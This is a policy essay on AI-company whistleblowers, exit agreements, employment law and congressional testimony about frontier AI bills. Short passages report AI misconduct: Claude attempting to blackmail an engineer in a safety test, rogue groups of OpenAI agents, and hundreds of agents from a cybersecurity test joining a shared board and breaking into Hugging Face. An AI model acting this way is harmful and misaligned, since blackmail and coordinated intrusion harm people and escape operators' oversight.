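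Confidentiality agreements, which are normal in the industry, protect a company's secrets, but non-disparagement clauses also restrict opinions. *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) says OpenAI's terms would have stopped former staff from criticizing the company even on the basis of public facts. A person under those terms could not safely have published a letter like the one William Saunders and Daniel Kokotajlo wrote about SB 1047, even though the press had already reported every incident in it.

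Kokotajlo refused to sign when he left in April 2024. After LessWrong user simeon_c suggested that donors should compensate him, Kokotajlo replied that the shares he was giving up were probably worth about 85% of his family's net worth. He later confirmed that this net worth included the shares, which would make them worth more than five times everything else the family owned. TIME put their value at about $2 million.

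He wrote that he wanted to remain able to criticize OpenAI, but did not yet know what he would say and was unsure whether the sacrifice was worth it. The confidentiality terms he had accepted when he joined still limited what he could say. Even so, his refusal is among the strongest costly signals from any insider, because he expected to lose most of what his family had.

The day after Vox's report, Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* reproduces the post, in which he also said he had not known about the provision and was "genuinely embarrassed".

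Vox then obtained company documents that made this harder to believe. Business Insider's *Despite recent apologies and reassurances, documents leaked to Vox show OpenAI pressured* (2024) covered the findings, including seven-day deadlines for signing complicated exit papers and Altman's signature on an April 2023 document. Gizmodo took the documents as a sign that Altman did know. Chief executives sign many legal papers, so his signature does not prove that he had read the relevant clause. But other senior executives had signed such documents too, so junior lawyers had not added the terms without approval.

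On 23 May, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel any vested shares, whether or not they had signed its exit agreement. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024), it also removed the non-disparagement clause from its exit papers and released most former staff from it. Those who had negotiated a mutual clause, in which OpenAI also promised not to criticize them, were still bound by it. Jason Kwon, who three months later signed OpenAI's letter against SB 1047, apologized for the distress.

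The message meant Kokotajlo would keep the shares he had expected to lose. Altman said staff had been revising the exit papers for about a month, but the company did not release its former employees until six days after Vox's first report. Press coverage probably hastened the decision.

### What *A Right to Warn* asked for

*A Right to Warn* followed on 4 June 2024, twelve days after OpenAI's retreat. Its signers asked AI companies, not legislators, to accept four principles:

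- Companies would not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks, or punish such criticism by interfering with vested equity.
- They would set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organization.
- They would let current and former employees raise concerns in public, provided that trade secrets stayed protected.
- They would not retaliate against anyone who published confidential information about risks after other processes had failed.

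An employee who only wants to sign a letter supporting a bill needs the company to tolerate public criticism. Proving to legislators that a particular model is dangerous might require revealing confidential information, which companies have more reason to resist. The employee could misjudge whether the internal reporting process had failed, or publish details that helped an attacker. *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* partly addresses these risks by accepting that staff should first use an adequate anonymous process if one exists, and should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily.

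Its larger weakness is that it relies on promises from companies its signers did not fully trust. A company that breaks a voluntary principle may face bad publicity, but an employee who has lost a job needs a legally enforceable right.

### The law on endorsing a bill

The First Amendment restricts only the government, so it does not stop a private company from firing someone for an opinion. Most of an employee's protection has to come from employment law.

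California protects employees' political activity more than most states do. Section 1101 of its Labor Code forbids employers to adopt or enforce rules that control employees' political activities. Section 1102 forbids them to use the threat of dismissal to make employees take up or abandon a political cause. The California Supreme Court held in *Gay Law Students Association v. Pacific Telephone* (1979) that "political activity" includes promoting a cause as well as a candidate. That definition easily covers a public letter supporting a bill.

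A later case, *Ali v. L.A. Focus Publication* (2003), more closely resembles a dissenting signer's situation. A newspaper editor said the publisher had fired him for criticizing a member of Congress on the radio, and a California appeals court let his claim proceed. The court accepted that a publisher may decide what its newspaper prints, but rejected the idea that it may fire someone for outside political conduct that contradicts its views. By the same reasoning, OpenAI can decide what its lobbyists tell the legislature but generally cannot punish a researcher for disagreeing on their own time.

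The two sections mainly cover rules and threats, however. If a company fires someone without announcing a rule or threat, that person may have to show that the dismissal reflected a policy or served as a warning to others. Section 98.6 of the code also forbids lesser penalties, such as demotion, for the same political activity. Since 2024, California has presumed that a penalty within 90 days of protected activity is retaliation, unless the employer can show otherwise. The presumption would not help a signer whom managers passed over for promotion six months later.

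Employees elsewhere may have less protection. New York's law on off-duty political activity clearly covers campaigning for a candidate, so it protects someone who campaigned for Alex Bores more than someone who signed a letter supporting his bill.

Federal labor law protects employees who act together for their "mutual aid or protection". In *Eastex v. NLRB* (1978), the US Supreme Court applied this protection to a union newsletter at a paper company. The newsletter had urged workers to write to Texas legislators against a provision that would weaken unions, and had criticized a veto of a higher minimum wage. The Court held that the protection covers workers who seek to improve their conditions through legislation, but said some political causes are too remote from their interests as employees to qualify.

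AI safety bills mostly address danger to the public, so employees' support for them is harder to protect under *Eastex*. The signers of the September 2024 statement could best have argued that SB 1047 protected whistleblowers at their own workplaces, but their statement did not mention that part of the bill. Mentioning it would have given them a stronger claim to federal protection.

The federal law also excludes supervisors, meaning people with real authority to hire, discipline or direct others. A research manager who signs alongside their team could therefore have less protection than the people they manage. California's Sections 1101 and 1102 do not exclude supervisors, so they matter most for senior staff.

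Section 1102.5 of the Labor Code covers disclosures rather than opinions, protecting employees who report suspected violations of law to the government or to someone in the company with authority to act. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* notes that the section does not cover reports of a serious public danger that breaks no law. The paper also warns that broad non-disclosure agreements can defeat a whistleblower law unless the law makes them unenforceable.

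### An engineer who quotes a safety test

Suppose an OpenAI engineer in San Francisco, who supervises nobody, signs a public letter supporting a state bill that the company formally opposes. The letter says that an unreleased OpenAI model recently helped testers solve a difficult step in making a pathogen, and it quotes from the internal test report. The law treats the engineer's support for the bill differently from the disclosure of internal test results.

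| What the engineer does | Main rules | Likely protection |
|---|---|---|
| Signs for the bill at home, in a personal capacity | Sections 1101, 1102 and 98.6 | Strong |
| Asks colleagues to sign outside working time | The same, plus federal labor law if the bill affects their own working conditions | Fairly strong |
| Quotes a test that OpenAI has already published | Sections 1101, 1102 and 98.6 | Strong |
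| Quotes the unpublished test in the letter | Confidentiality agreement and trade secret law | Weak |
| Reports the test to the attorney general | Section 1102.5 if it suggests a violation of law, or SB 53 if the engineer and the danger qualify | Strong if the conditions are met |
| Sends the test privately to the senator who wrote the bill | No rule written for this case | Uncertain |

The engineer's duty of confidentiality applies when the letter includes something they learned at work that OpenAI has not published, even if the information is true or would help legislators. The company could dismiss the engineer for revealing it, and could sue for damages or an order against further disclosure. If the company's real motive were to punish the engineer for the endorsement, the disclosure would give it a lawful explanation, and the engineer would have to persuade a court that this explanation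 was a pretext.

The engineer could lawfully tell the attorney general about the same test, but only if the report meets the conditions of one of the whistleblower laws. Under section 1102.5, the engineer needs reasonable cause to believe that OpenAI has violated a law or regulation. A frightening result is not enough by itself, because a developer may find a danger in testing and deal with it properly. SB 53, in force since January 2026, also covers some catastrophic dangers that break no law, but it protects only certain staff.

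Signers are safest when their letter relies on published evidence and they report confidential information separately through a protected channel. Leaving out the confidential information makes the letter somewhat less persuasive, as it did in September 2024.

Signing anonymously would help protect an employee who endorsed a bill, but it would do much less for one who quoted a confidential test report. If only twenty people had seen the report, OpenAI could quickly narrow down who had revealed it. Leaving the company first would not solve the problem either, because confidentiality duties normally continue after the job ends.

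### DeepMind staff in Britain

The California Labor Code would not normally protect Google DeepMind's staff in London. Britain's Human Rights Act protects freedom of expression mainly against public bodies and does not directly bind private employers. But employers in Britain need a fair reason to dismiss someone and must act reasonably, whereas most American employers need no reason.

Employees in Britain generally need two years' service before they can claim unfair dismissal, a period due to fall to six months in January 2027. The requirement does not apply to employees dismissed mainly for their political opinions or affiliation. A tribunal would still have to decide whether the dismissal was unfair, and DeepMind might argue that the employee had damaged its business or pretended to speak for it. Writing in a personal capacity, as the 2024 signers did, would weaken that argument.

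Equality law might also protect signers. In *Grainger v. Nicholson* (2009), an appeal tribunal held that a sincere belief about man-made climate change could count as a protected philosophical belief. A serious conviction that AI threatens humanity might also qualify, though an opinion on the reporting deadlines in a Californian bill probably would not.

British whistleblower law is broader than section 1102.5 because it covers information about a likely danger to anyone's health or safety, even if no one has broken the law. A contract cannot override it. But it protects disclosures of information, not opinions, and it favors reports to the employer or an official regulator. A DeepMind engineer who described a confidential test in an open letter to the governor of California would have to meet much stricter conditions, including that going public was reasonable.

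British staff may also find it harder to resign in protest. Press reports in 2025 said that some DeepMind contracts kept people from joining a competitor for up to a year. California generally refuses to enforce such clauses.

### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act on 15 May 2025 with Chris Coons, a Democrat, and four other senators. Grassley's office linked the bill to a letter he sent Sam Altman in 2024 about OpenAI's non-disclosure and exit agreements.

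Under the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, an employer could not punish current or former employees or contractors for reporting three kinds of problem:

- a security lapse that could let someone steal advanced AI;
- a violation of federal law in developing, deploying or using AI;
- a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security.

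A whistleblower would need only a reasonable belief that a problem existed. They could report it to a regulator, law enforcement, any member of Congress, or someone in the company with authority to act. The danger would not have to reach the catastrophic scale that SB 53 requires.

A person who suffered retaliation would first complain to the Department of Labor. If the department had not reached a final decision within 180 days, they could sue in federal court and ask for a jury. A successful claimant would get their job back, twice their lost pay with interest, and compensation, including legal costs. No contract could waive these rights or force the dispute into private arbitration.

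The Senate bill and its House companion are both still pending, according to Smulison's *The Future of AI Regulation*. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* describes a letter from 22 groups to Bill Cassidy, the Republican who chairs the committee responsible for the bill. In June 2026, Grassley and Coons offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill. Sayidali and colleagues considered the amendment the proposal's best chance of a vote, because Congress treats the defense bill as one it must pass. Like the superintelligence ban, the standalone bills will expire if Congress does not pass them by January 2027.

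The most detailed criticism comes from supporters who work on whistleblower protection and want a stronger version. Gitau and colleagues object to the words "failure to appropriately respond", which would require an employee to show both that a danger existed and that the company had handled it badly. The company could point to almost any precaution as an appropriate response. Gitau and colleagues would protect a report of the danger itself, as the law for federal employees already does.

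The bill also leaves out violations of state law, although California and New York have the main American laws on frontier AI. To be protected, an employee who found that a company was breaking SB 53 would have to show that the same facts also revealed a federal violation, a security lapse or a substantial danger. The bill also would not clearly protect researchers at outside organizations who test a developer's models without being its employees or paid contractors, and the developer could withdraw their access.

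The bill's provisions on money are uncertain because a court may not count shares as lost pay. In *Shah v. Skillz*, a court held that stock options are not wages. An Anthropic engineer who received half their pay in equity could win a case under the bill and still spend years arguing about that half. The bill's ban on workplace discrimination might apply if a company withdrew a worker's visa sponsorship, but the text does not mention immigration. Gitau and colleagues propose letting affected workers stay in the country and work for up to two years, with renewals while the case continues.

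Non-disclosure agreements would remain a problem under the bill, which protects people who speak but does not ban contracts that frighten them into silence. Sayidali and colleagues cite a March 2026 federal audit report that found broad agreements discourage reporting even when they are unenforceable. Under a securities rule, companies can already face penalties merely for imposing such agreements, and one company paid $18 million. The AI bill contains no similar rule and no separate fine for retaliation.

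The bill would also do little for someone who only signed a letter about legislation. It would protect an employee who privately sent a worrying test result to a member of Congress working on federal AI legislation, if the report met the bill's conditions. But it does not list the press, state legislators or governors as recipients, so had it been law in September 2024, it would not clearly have protected an OpenAI engineer who sent test results to Governor Newsom.

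## How much weight lawmakers gave to insiders

Lawmakers have often quoted insiders and have written whistleblower protections, one of the insiders' main demands, into several bills. There is much less evidence that insiders changed anyone's vote, and in several cases they could not have, because lawmakers voted before the insiders spoke out.

### The Senate hearing of September 2024

On 17 September 2024, eight days after the staff statement on SB 1047, a Senate Judiciary subcommittee questioned four former AI company insiders. Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, chaired the hearing, and Josh Hawley was the senior Republican. William Saunders had worked at OpenAI, Margaret Mitchell at Google and David Evan Harris at Meta. Helen Toner had been on OpenAI's board but never on its staff.

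The requests below come from Hendrix's *Transcript* (2024).

| Witness | Inside experience | Main requests to Congress |
|---|---|---|
| Toner | OpenAI board, 2021–2023 | Transparency rules, outside audits, whistleblower protections, clearer liability, safety research, more technical staff in government |
| Saunders | OpenAI, until February 2024 | Outside testing before and after release, an independent oversight body, legal protection and a government contact point for whistleblowers |
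| Mitchell | Google, from 2016 | Research funding, mandatory documentation of data and models, support for whistleblowers |
| Harris | Meta, 2018–2023 | Liability, licensing, hard-to-remove marks on AI-generated content |

Saunders said that for long periods, security flaws at OpenAI would have let him or hundreds of other employees bypass access controls and steal the company's most advanced models, including GPT-4. This was far more specific than anything in the SB 1047 statement, but no senator asked him about it during questioning.

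Hawley was more interested in whether Sam Altman had told the subcommittee the truth. He read Toner a passage from Altman's 2023 testimony about OpenAI's extensive testing and outside reviews, and asked if it was accurate. Although Toner had voted to remove Altman as chief executive, she answered that one could accurately describe the company that way, which made her other criticisms easier to believe. She added that the real questions were how much testing was enough and who decided.

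Blumenthal took up whistleblower law. Saunders wanted protection for employees who report a danger to society even if no law has been broken. Toner explained that many worrying practices are legal because there are so few rules on AI. Blumenthal repeated their point and called it "very important".

Other senators mostly talked about bills they already had. Amy Klobuchar asked about deepfakes in election ads and payment for journalists, and Marsha Blackburn asked about privacy. John Kennedy asked what licensing would achieve. He told the witnesses that the American people didn't understand what the witnesses were saying, adding, "frankly, many times, neither do I."

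Blumenthal and Hawley had published a framework for AI legislation a year earlier, with licensing, an independent oversight body and liability for harm. Harris said he would have recommended its main elements even if he had never read it. His agreement was useful to them, but it is not evidence that insiders changed the senators' minds.

Newsom first spoke publicly of SB 1047's "chilling effect" on the same day. When Blumenthal asked about California, Harris discussed two election deepfake bills he had helped write. He also said licensing and liability would be costly for a state to enforce, which was closer to OpenAI's preference for federal rules than to the SB 1047 signers' argument.

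### The hearing and later bills

Bills seldom cite hearings, so any influence from testimony has to be inferred from a bill's content and sponsors. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, matches the testimony most closely. It would protect employees who report a substantial danger even if their company had broken no law, a protection that Saunders and Toner had described as missing. Three of its six original sponsors, Hawley, Blackburn and Klobuchar, had questioned the witnesses.

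But the bill's text does not mention the hearing, and Senator Grassley's office traced the bill to his own letter to Altman about OpenAI's agreements with its staff. *A Right to Warn* had described the same gap three months before the hearing. The bill would also not create the dedicated contact point that Saunders wanted.

Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would make developers submit advanced models to a federal testing program before release. The requirement resembles what Saunders asked for, though the two senators had favored strong federal oversight since 2023.

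By December 2026, Congress had stronger proposals. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) described three serious bills on frontier AI, each of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would go furthest by requiring approval before any release.

Harris had asked for licensing two years earlier, but so had Altman in 2023. Hashim and colleagues noted that Schiff's bill would in effect formalize what the Trump administration was already doing. Several people had reached the same idea in different ways, so the 2024 witnesses cannot take much credit for it.

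### Later testimony

Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former Facebook policy director, testified to a Senate subcommittee in April 2025 about Meta's dealings with China. She had left in 2017, years before Meta trained frontier models, and her testimony was not about a safety bill.

Two months later, Anthropic's Jack Clark appeared before a House committee. He was a current insider, but he spoke for his employer. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Congress Asks Better Questions* describes Representative Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, asking him about a test in which Claude tried to blackmail an engineer. Clark said that safety testing might reduce such risks. "I'm not sure I feel a lot better," Dunn replied. Dunn knew about the test because Anthropic had published it, so he did not need a dissenting employee to tell him.

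On 30 September 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo testified to a Senate Homeland Security subcommittee that Hawley chaired. The first of his two recommendations in *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (Kokotajlo, 2026) was much more transparency. He said that OpenAI had suffered several incidents involving rogue groups of AI agents, but had let the outside evaluator METR investigate only one and spend only six days on its premises.

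His second recommendation was to limit the computing power that companies use for AI research. He cited estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic each used about half of their computing power this way, and suggested cutting it to about 10%. The rest could go to safety research or to cheaper services for customers. He said that if companies were really slowing down, the trend toward automated research should visibly bend.

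By then Kokotajlo had been out of OpenAI for two and a half years. He partly made up for this by quoting to the Senate Dan Selsam, a researcher who still worked there, who had written that "models will increasingly seem aligned even when they are not."

The most detailed evidence about OpenAI came from METR's president, Chris Painter, who had never worked there. Liu (2026), in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, reported his testimony that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents in a cybersecurity test, that roughly 1,200 of them had joined a shared message board, and that about 700 had taken part in breaking into Hugging Face. Former employees have less of an advantage over other witnesses when a company gives outsiders access, even for six days.

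Senators responded to the two recommendations differently. Andy Kim, the senior Democrat, worried that companies might never report many incidents, which fits Kokotajlo's case for transparency. Hawley focused on liability, saying "if you break it, you pay for it." Liu did not report any senator taking up the limit on computing power. Democrat Gary Peters and Republican Joni Ernst both feared that slowing down would help China, though another Democrat, Ruben Gallego, doubted that the Chinese government would let AI agents operate unchecked. Hawley said Altman had declined an invitation to appear.

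Five days later, Kokotajlo also testified to the New York City Council, with Jacob Coxon and Alex Turner. The council was considering a package of AI bills from its speaker, Julie Menin, who had urged AI whistleblowers to testify (The Straits Times, *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing*, 2026). Coxon came voluntarily, but the council took the rare step of subpoenaing the other two (Gioino, *It's 'more likely than not' humanity loses control*, 2026). A subpoena can help a witness who has signed a confidentiality agreement, because a private contract is generally not a valid reason to refuse to answer.

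Coxon told the council that AI now wrote most of the code at the companies and that "people do not check it that carefully anymore." He was describing ordinary working practice rather than making a forecast, and his information was recent because he had left Anthropic only a month before. Representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta also attended but could not say how large the risk was.

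At these hearings, all the insiders who criticized their companies were former employees. No current employee appears to have testified in Congress for an AI safety bill that their employer formally opposed.

### Why statements against one's own interest persuade

Hawley gave the usual argument for listening to insiders in his opening remarks at the 2024 hearing. He said that executives who came before the subcommittee "always seem to have a very significant financial interest in what they're saying", whereas these witnesses had less reason to give an overly favorable account.

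Michael Spence's economics paper *Job Market Signaling* (1973) argues that a signal is informative if sending it is harder for people who lack the quality it is meant to show. A signature on a letter about AI is then informative to the extent that someone who didn't believe the letter would be unwilling to accept the consequences of signing. American courts use similar reasoning. They normally exclude secondhand statements but can admit one that was so damaging to the speaker that a reasonable person would have made it only if it were true.

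An experiment suggests that ordinary readers think this way too. In *On Increasing the Persuasiveness of a Low Prestige Communicator* (1966), Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams gave people a newspaper interview with a habitual criminal, who argued for more lenient courts in one version and stricter courts in another. Other readers saw the same arguments attributed to a respected public official.

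When the criminal argued for leniency, he persuaded nobody, and opinion moved slightly the other way. When he argued for stricter courts, which could only hurt him, he was about as persuasive as the official. Readers evidently considered the speaker's motives and overlooked his bad reputation when he had nothing to gain.

An OpenAI engineer who supports a law that could reduce the value of their own shares is in a similar position. But the experiment is only a rough guide to how legislators would respond. Its readers had no stake in the result and heard from one person at a time, while a legislator hears from dozens of interested parties and must think about donors and the next election.

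Legislators also choose whom to hear. In *How Are Politicians Informed?*, Pamela Ban, Ju Yeon Park and Hye Young You (2023) compiled records of 755,540 witnesses at congressional hearings between 1960 and 2018 and found that partisan considerations affected how much committees turned to outsiders for information, and which outsiders they turned to. Blumenthal and Hawley invited four people who favored regulation to their subcommittee's hearing on it, so the choice of witnesses partly explains why they agreed with one another.

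### How far a few signatures should move a lawmaker

One can estimate how much weight a short list of names should get. The numbers in this example are illustrative.

Suppose a state senator thinks there is a 30% chance that a company's models pose a severe risk. Ten of the company's 1,000 employees then sign a letter saying the models do pose such a risk. The senator assumes that each employee has a 1% chance of signing if the risk is real and a 0.5% chance if it is not, since a few people will sign such a letter anyway.

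Each signature is twice as likely if the risk is real, so ten independent signatures multiply the odds by 2 ten times over, or 1,024. A single employee's silence tells the senator almost nothing, because 99% would stay silent in one case and 99.5% in the other. But 990 people stayed silent, and together they divide the odds by about 147:

(0.01 / 0.005)^10 × (0.99 / 0.995)^990 ≈ 7

The senator started with odds of 3 to 7. Multiplying by 7 gives 3 to 1, so the estimate rises from 30% to 75%.

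That is too big a change, because the calculation assumes the signers decided independently. If the ten are friends who talked each other into it, their letter is closer to one piece of evidence than to ten. Suppose such a group had a 60% chance of publishing a letter if the risk were real and a 40% chance if it were not. The odds would then rise by only half, and the estimate would go from 30% to 39%.

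The answer also depends on how many signatures the senator expected. If 5% of staff would sign when the danger was real, there should have been about 50 signatures, and ten would be strong evidence that the danger was not real. In 2024, about 0.9% of OpenAI's employees and 0.5% of Google DeepMind's signed in support of SB 1047. Nobody had a good estimate of how many people would normally contradict their employer in public over a bill, so both sides could interpret those figures in their own favor.

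This arithmetic is little help in judging whether a bill is good. An employee who thinks the models are dangerous might sign in support of a badly drafted bill as readily as a good one, so the signature should hardly change the senator's opinion of the bill's audit rules.

### Reasons to discount insiders, and some replies

Employees who are worried about AI are more likely to sign letters than those who aren't. This matters a great deal if a lawmaker treats the signers as a sample of staff opinion, but much less if the lawmaker wants to know whether some informed people think the danger is real. Company lobbyists are no more representative, since management selects them. An anonymous survey of all staff would give a fairer picture of opinion, but the answers would be less believable than signatures because respondents would risk nothing by giving them.

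The signers may also share a social and intellectual circle, in which case fifty of them may be repeating one argument. Kokotajlo and Saunders, for example, signed the same two letters in 2024 and had both worked on safety or governance at the same company. Kokotajlo also runs a research group on the future of AI, so he has a professional interest in people taking his forecasts seriously, even though he was prepared to give up most of his family's wealth to speak freely.

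The witnesses at the 2024 hearing came from quite different backgrounds. Mitchell, best known for her work on the bias and documentation of AI models, told senators that she did not know what "human level intelligence" would mean for an AI system. Saunders thought there was at least a 10% chance of something catastrophically dangerous within about three years. But both wanted more disclosure and better protection for whistleblowers.

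Harris told a related story about attending conferences organized by Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist, with hundreds of people trying to stop AI from wiping out humanity. Harris worked on elections and children's safety and found it hard to decide what he thought about extinction. But he found "almost no disagreement" between his list of policies and theirs. When people want the same rules, a lawmaker can act without first settling their disagreement about the danger.

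The objection that **insiders know models better than law** is harder to answer. When asked about liability, Toner said she was not an expert on it. Harris helped write two deepfake bills that became law, but a federal judge struck both down in 2025. A committee can address this by also inviting lawyers, as Hawley did for a 2026 hearing. Paul Ohm, a Georgetown law professor, testified there about which existing laws might already apply to OpenAI's agents. He also recommended strict liability, which does not require proof of carelessness, when AI agents cause death, injury or damage to critical infrastructure.

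Some insiders may gain from rules that burden their employer's competitors. This is a fair reason to discount an Anthropic employee's support for a bill whose requirements Anthropic already meets. It hardly applies to the 37 signers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta in 2024, because those companies thought SB 1047 would hurt their businesses. Former employees' financial interests need closer scrutiny, because someone who left OpenAI for Anthropic may hold shares in both.

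### Being quoted, and changing a bill

Quotation is the easiest kind of influence to find. The Assembly committee's analysis of SB 1047 opened with *A Right to Warn*, and Sanders used Coxon's resignation to promote a bill he had already announced. Hawley did much the same in September 2026, when he opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. The break-in alone gave him ample grounds, but Kapko (2026) reported in *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* that he used the recent warnings about existential risk to bolster the inquiry.

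Lawmakers have also spoken up for insiders. *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that OpenAI fired three employees in October 2026, one of whom said, "I believe we were fired for prioritizing safety." Later that month, twenty House Democrats wrote to Altman asking him to protect whistleblowers and to keep a pause on the company's models until there was independent oversight, according to *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026). Lawmakers risk little by signing such a letter, and Altman was free to ignore it.

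To change a bill or a vote, insiders have to speak early enough, and they often didn't.

| What insiders did | Date | State of the legislation |
|---|---|---|
| Published *A Right to Warn* | 4 June 2024 | The California Senate had passed SB 1047 on 21 May; the Assembly could still amend it |
| Saunders and Kokotajlo answered OpenAI | 22 August 2024 | The Assembly amended SB 1047 for the last time that day and voted on 28 August |
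| Staff of AI companies asked Newsom to sign | 9 September 2024 | Both chambers had voted |
| Employees donated to Alex Bores | From late 2025 | New York's legislature had passed the RAISE Act in June |
| Coxon resigned from Anthropic | 8 September 2026 | Sanders and Casar had announced their bill on 3 September |

*A Right to Warn* came at the best time to influence lawmakers. The provisions most clearly connected to insiders are the whistleblower protections, which Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said she had helped add because of their reports. A legislator's explanation of her own amendment is about the strongest evidence of this kind, though she also had an interest in citing sympathetic witnesses.

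In SB 1047, legislators protected only reports made to officials or within the company, although the signers had also asked for freedom to warn the public. SB 53 later set the same limit.

Representatives Lofgren and Eshoo opposed SB 1047 as a whole but supported its whistleblower protections. On this subject the insiders were describing their own contracts and working conditions, so their expertise was hard to dispute. Still, Newsom vetoed SB 1047, California legislators limited the protections in a later bill to certain safety staff, and New York legislators removed similar protections from the RAISE Act before passing it.

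The bills' other safety requirements are much harder to trace to insiders. SB 1047 already had its central testing and shutdown duties when the Senate passed it, two weeks before *A Right to Warn* was published. The largest changes that summer followed requests that Anthropic made as a company. Anthropic was a potential supporter of the bill, and its one detailed letter did more to change the text than the two letters from insiders.

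### Changing a vote

The August letter from Saunders and Kokotajlo was the only one of these statements to reach California's legislators shortly before a floor vote. No Assembly member is known to have changed sides because of it. The bill passed, but it was already likely to pass. The Senate had approved an earlier, stricter version 32 to 1 before either man had commented publicly on the bill.

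Comparing the bills with one another doesn't help much either. SB 1047 had the most visible staff support and failed, while SB 53 had very little and became law. But employees had more reason to speak up for SB 1047 because it was in trouble, so the difference in outcomes doesn't show that staff support was useless or harmful.

None of the main frontier AI bills in Congress had reached a floor vote by early December 2026, so the only available measure is what members were willing to propose. In September, a Senate draft would have overridden state AI laws, but none of the three bills that Hashim and colleagues described in December would override stronger state laws. They called this "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable".

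Coxon's resignation and the testimony that followed probably contributed to lawmakers' interest, but so did the midterm elections and the Hugging Face break-in. Liu wrote that the break-in was the September hearing's main example of why the danger was no longer hypothetical. Insiders had been giving Congress similar warnings since 2024, but members became much more interested after AI agents attacked a real company.

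Researchers can measure this kind of influence, at least for simpler campaigns. *Does Grassroots Lobbying Work?* (Daniel Bergan, 2009) describes an experiment in New Hampshire in which supporters of an anti-smoking bill emailed a random selection of state legislators. Those who received the emails were substantially more likely to vote for the bill. Nobody has tried this with letters from AI company staff, and campaigners trying to win a close vote have little reason to leave half of the legislators uncontacted for comparison.
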